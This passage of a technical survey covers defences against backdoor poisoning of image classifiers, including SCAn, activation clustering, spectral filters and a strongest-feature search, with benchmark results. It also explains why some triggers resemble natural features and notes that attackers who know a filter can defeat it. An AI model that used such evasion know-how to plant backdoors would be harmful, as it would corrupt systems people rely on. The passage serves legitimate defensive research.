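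Two centres also fit a clean class better than one. Cutting a bell-shaped cloud in half lowers the total by about 0.64 per image, so a large J alone is not suspicious. SCAn therefore compares each class with the others. It subtracts the median J of all the classes from the class's own J, divides by a robust estimate of the spread, and reports the class as poisoned if the result is more than about 7.4. The published method first standardises J using a chi-squared distribution, but the subtraction and division cancel that step. Most classes have to be clean for the comparison to work.

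### How well SCAn works

Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with activation clustering, which looks for two clusters within each class. For each kind of trigger, they used 1,376 backdoored networks trained on GTSRB, the German traffic sign dataset, and 320 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of clean classes that each method wrongly flagged when it caught 95% of the poisoned classes.

| Trigger and dataset | SCAn | Activation clustering |
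|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, GTSRB | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| Source-specific, GTSRB | 0.15% | 77.5% |
| Source-specific, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 21.1% |

A GTSRB network with one poisoned class has 42 clean ones. Given their false-alarm rates, SCAn would raise about one false alarm for every 16 such networks, while activation clustering would raise about 33 in each network.

SCAn can also check images as they arrive. On GTSRB, it caught 95% of the images with source-specific triggers and wrongly flagged 0.32% of clean ones. These tests measure only detection, not how well a network retrained on the remaining data would resist the trigger.

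Unlike the spectral filter and SPECTRE, SCAn needs some clean images, and the comparison used 1,000. In other tests, 0.3% of the dataset was enough, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. It needs more clean data when an attacker targets many classes. With 1% of the dataset as its clean set, it began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers with different target labels.

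SCAn assumes that variation is the same in every class. This suits faces and traffic signs, where images of the same class differ mainly in lighting and pose. The assumption is harder to justify for ImageNet, which includes both fish and dogs, but SCAn also detected source-specific triggers there.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering dates from the same year as the spectral filter and needs no trusted data. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take each training example's representation from the last hidden layer and reduce it to ten numbers. They then split each class into two clusters using k-means, which places two centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from the examples to their nearest centres.

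Because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned. An unusually small cluster is suspicious, as is a high silhouette score, which means the clusters are compact and far apart. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed examples. If the new network assigns more of them to some other class than to the class they are labeled with, the cluster is probably poisoned, and that other class is the one the attacker took the examples from.

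On handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering the learned representations sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so this method also depends on what the network has learned. Clustering the representations made no errors on American traffic signs or on film reviews whose trigger was a signature at the end. In all of these tests, at least about a tenth of the target class was poisoned.

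Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also tried classes with natural subgroups. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and clustering still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. This class was more varied than the merged cats and dogs on which Tran and colleagues tested their filter, but again training did not require the network to separate subgroups that shared a label. Clustering also found all the poison in a class of warning signs that ranged from pedestrian crossings to merging lanes. But the silhouette score for that class was 0.09 with or without poison, so a defender could not have used it to tell that the class was poisoned.

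Small groups are harder for k-means to isolate. Cutting a class in half along its widest direction reduces the average squared distance between images and their cluster centers by about 0.64σ², where σ is the standard deviation in that direction. Splitting off the poisoned images instead reduces it by ε(1−ε)|Δ|², where ε is the poisoned fraction of the class and Δ is the difference between the poisoned and clean means. By this rough estimate, 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones need a shift of about 2.8σ to get their own cluster, and 50 need about 8σ. If a source-specific trigger produces a smaller shift, k-means may cut the class in half.

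### Combining clustering with spectral scores

Tamang (2026), who found the spectral ranking close to chance when half of a class was poisoned, also combined that ranking with activation clustering. An image's combined score is the average of its spectral rank within its class (from 0 to 1) and a flag. The flag is 1 if the image is in the smaller cluster and that cluster makes up at most 35% of the class, and 0 otherwise.

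The study, aimed at medical imaging, used PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia, with 4,708 training images. The attack added a white square to pneumonia X-rays and labelled them normal. The next table gives averages over five training runs. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The fourth column, calculated from the class sizes, shows the highest AUROC that a perfect spectral filter could reach when ranks within each class replace the scores.

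| Dataset | Share of all data poisoned | Spectral AUROC | Highest possible | Poison found by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 0.96 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 0.85 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0.78 | 0% | 0.545 |

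On the X-rays, the spectral filter alone ranked the poisoned images almost perfectly within their class. Its AUROC was far lower than the combined score's because ranking within each class creates ties between classes. Clustering mainly added information about which class was poisoned.

The study doesn't show that the combination is better than clustering alone. With 10% of the X-rays poisoned, clustering flagged 99.5% of the poisoned images and no clean ones. Those flags have an AUROC of about 0.998, slightly higher than the combined score's 0.996.

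On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, the clustering rule flagged nothing in any class. The poisoned images made up half of the target class, so a cluster that contained them all would have exceeded the 35% limit. Tamang considers this a likely explanation but didn't inspect the clusters. Without any flags, the combined score gave the same ranking as the spectral score, and that ranking was close to chance.

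### When a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

Some poisoned examples may be impossible to recognise by any statistical test. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. When they pasted hats onto correctly labelled pictures of cats, a network trained on those pictures became more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat.

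Suppose a dataset contains many photographs of cats in hats. An attacker may have added the hats, or the photographs may come from a website whose users dress up their cats. If both processes produce the same dataset, a detector that examines only the data has to give the same result in both cases, so it will either miss the attack or flag legitimate photographs.

Tennis balls misled an ImageNet classifier whose training data had not been poisoned. A filter would have no altered examples to find, and deleting every picture with a tennis ball would eliminate the "tennis ball" class.

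*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers that already worked in ordinary networks. Silhouette scores for clean images alone overlapped with those for clean and triggered images together, and many clean sets had high scores.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence requires some assumption. Spectral filtering, SPECTRE and activation clustering assume that the network's representations separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues also point out that attackers who know which filter a defender uses can break the separation it relies on.

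The argument rules out a detector that works for every dataset and every trigger, but it doesn't show that detection usually fails. A defender can safely be suspicious if 500 planes labelled as birds all have a grey pixel in the same place, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that pattern. The hat experiment shows that hats work as a trigger, but it doesn't show that filters miss them. The argument strictly applies only to perfect forgeries, and a pasted hat may leave traces that a real one doesn't.

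A defender may not need to know whether an attacker added the hats to the training data or they occurred there naturally, because a classifier that mistakes dogs in hats for cats has a fault worth fixing in either case.

### What a defender gains from knowing the possible triggers

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that detection becomes possible when the defender knows more about the attack. Their setting has two classes, and the poisoned examples have the wrong labels. The defender knows every change an attacker might make to an input, but not which one the attacker chose. None of these changes alters the input's true class.

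The defender trains a classifier to give each training example its label even after any change from a set of possible triggers. Suppose one trigger is a grey pixel, and the data contains ordinary planes as well as planes with the pixel that are labelled as birds. A classifier that ignores the pixel will contradict the labels on the poisoned planes, while one that uses it to predict "bird" will misclassify ordinary planes once the pixel is added. With enough poison, every classifier makes many errors, and the defender can reject the dataset. If the best classifier makes few errors, it resists the trigger.

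The proof requires enough data and a limited family of classifiers. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, training error rose with the share of poisoned examples, as the theorem predicts.

This procedure shows that a dataset contains poison but doesn't identify the poisoned examples. Under similar assumptions, Manoj and Blum prove that removing enough poison and learning a classifier that resists backdoors are nearly equivalent problems. A method that solves one can be turned into a method that solves the other.

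They also prove that a backdoor needs spare capacity in the model. Their measure, memorization capacity, counts how many separate sets of unusual inputs a classifier can label arbitrarily without changing its predictions on ordinary data. If this capacity is zero for the inputs that a trigger can produce, no attack in their setting can succeed. For a linear classifier on d-dimensional inputs whose clean data varies in only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s when the attacker can add any fixed pattern, so unused dimensions leave room for a backdoor.

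The hats fall outside this setting because the cats have correct labels, but similar knowledge would still help. A defender who suspected that hats were a trigger could add them to pictures of every class, so that a hat no longer predicted "cat". This could remove the backdoor without identifying any poisoned images, but the main difficulty is suspecting hats in the first place.

### Looking for the strongest feature

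Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it contains a red square. Let g(k) be the network's average output on images with the feature when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. The output here is the score for the image's own label minus the highest score for any other label, and the images tested are not in the training set. The strength of the feature is

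s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the effect of adding one more example with the feature.

If there are p poisoned examples and each network trains on a random share α of the data, a typical network trains on αp of them. The assumption is that, at this number of examples, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in p examples. A working trigger must be strong at some number of examples, because the network fails to respond to it without poison and responds reliably after training on all p. But it need not be strong at αp, which is why the assumption failed in one of the eight attacks until Khaddaj and colleagues used smaller subsets.

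The method uses datamodels to estimate the strength of features, because measuring every possible feature directly would be infeasible. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts a network's output on one image from which images the network was trained on. Each training image's weight in the formula estimates its influence on that output. The strength of a feature is then approximately the average influence that images with the feature have on each other, minus the average influence that other images have on them.

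Finding the poisoned images therefore means searching for the group of images that most strongly reinforce each other. If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin, the poisoned images are provably the best group of size p. The required margin depends on the error of the linear formulas and on an unspecified constant, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

An exact search takes too long, and the defender doesn't know p. The method instead tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120, with 1,000 random starting groups for each. It swaps images in and out of each group as long as this improves the result. The images that appear most often in the final groups get the highest scores, with appearances in smaller groups counting for more.

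The next table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after each defence. The two wrong-label attacks at each poison ratio used different triggers. "Altered" images had small adversarial changes that made them harder to classify. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier method that assumes poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Attack and poison ratio | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral filter | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
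|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Correct labels, altered, 1.5% | 15.7% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Correct labels, altered, 5% | 58.6% | 45.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
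| Correct labels, unaltered, 5% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Correct labels, unaltered, 10% | 50.6% | 44.8% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The strongest-feature method was the only one that kept every attack below 4%. Its advantage over inverse self-paced learning comes entirely from the last two attacks, since inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in the other six. SPECTRE did worse than the original spectral filter in all six attacks for which Khaddaj and colleagues report its results, whereas Hayase and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments.

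The method also requires a lot of computation. For each attack, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. They then discarded 10% of the training data, or 20% in one attack, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

### Rare but legitimate examples

A strong feature isn't always a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate feature strength with a rare dog breed. Adding one picture of the breed improves a network's accuracy on it, whereas adding one picture of grass makes little difference. Their method could therefore give high scores to the rare dogs, especially in a dataset without poisoned examples.

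Representation-based methods have the same difficulty, since harmless outliers can lie as far from the rest of their class as poisoned images do. In a large collection of face photographs, Tang and colleagues found that classes with both baby and adult pictures of the same person had higher SCAn scores than other clean classes, though still well below those of poisoned classes.

When Tamang ran activation clustering on CIFAR-10 data that contained no poison, it falsely flagged 1,731 images in one training run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three. Tamang did not determine the cause but suggested natural subgroups as a possibility. The two counts equal 34.6% and 30.0% of a 5,000-image class, so k-means may have split one class unevenly, leaving a cluster just small enough to flag. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also saw clean classes split as unevenly as 30 to 70.

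Their retraining check could identify some of these groups as clean, because it uses labels as well as distances. But a network trained without a rare breed may classify it as another animal, and the check would then flag legitimate pictures as poisoned. A network trained without the hat pictures would probably still classify the cats in them correctly, so the check would miss the poisoning.

False alarms can do harm that barely changes overall accuracy. Suppose that a rare subgroup makes up 2% of one CIFAR-10 class and the filter discards all 100 of its training images. Even if the retrained network then misclassifies every test image from that subgroup, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. To notice such losses, a defender has to measure accuracy on each subgroup.

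A person can catch some of these mistakes before the defender deletes anything. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest displaying a cluster as a mosaic of small pictures. In their traffic-sign experiment, the mosaic of a cluster labelled "speed limit" clearly showed stop signs with stickers on them. A mosaic of rare dogs would look legitimate, but so would a mosaic of well-disguised poisoned images.
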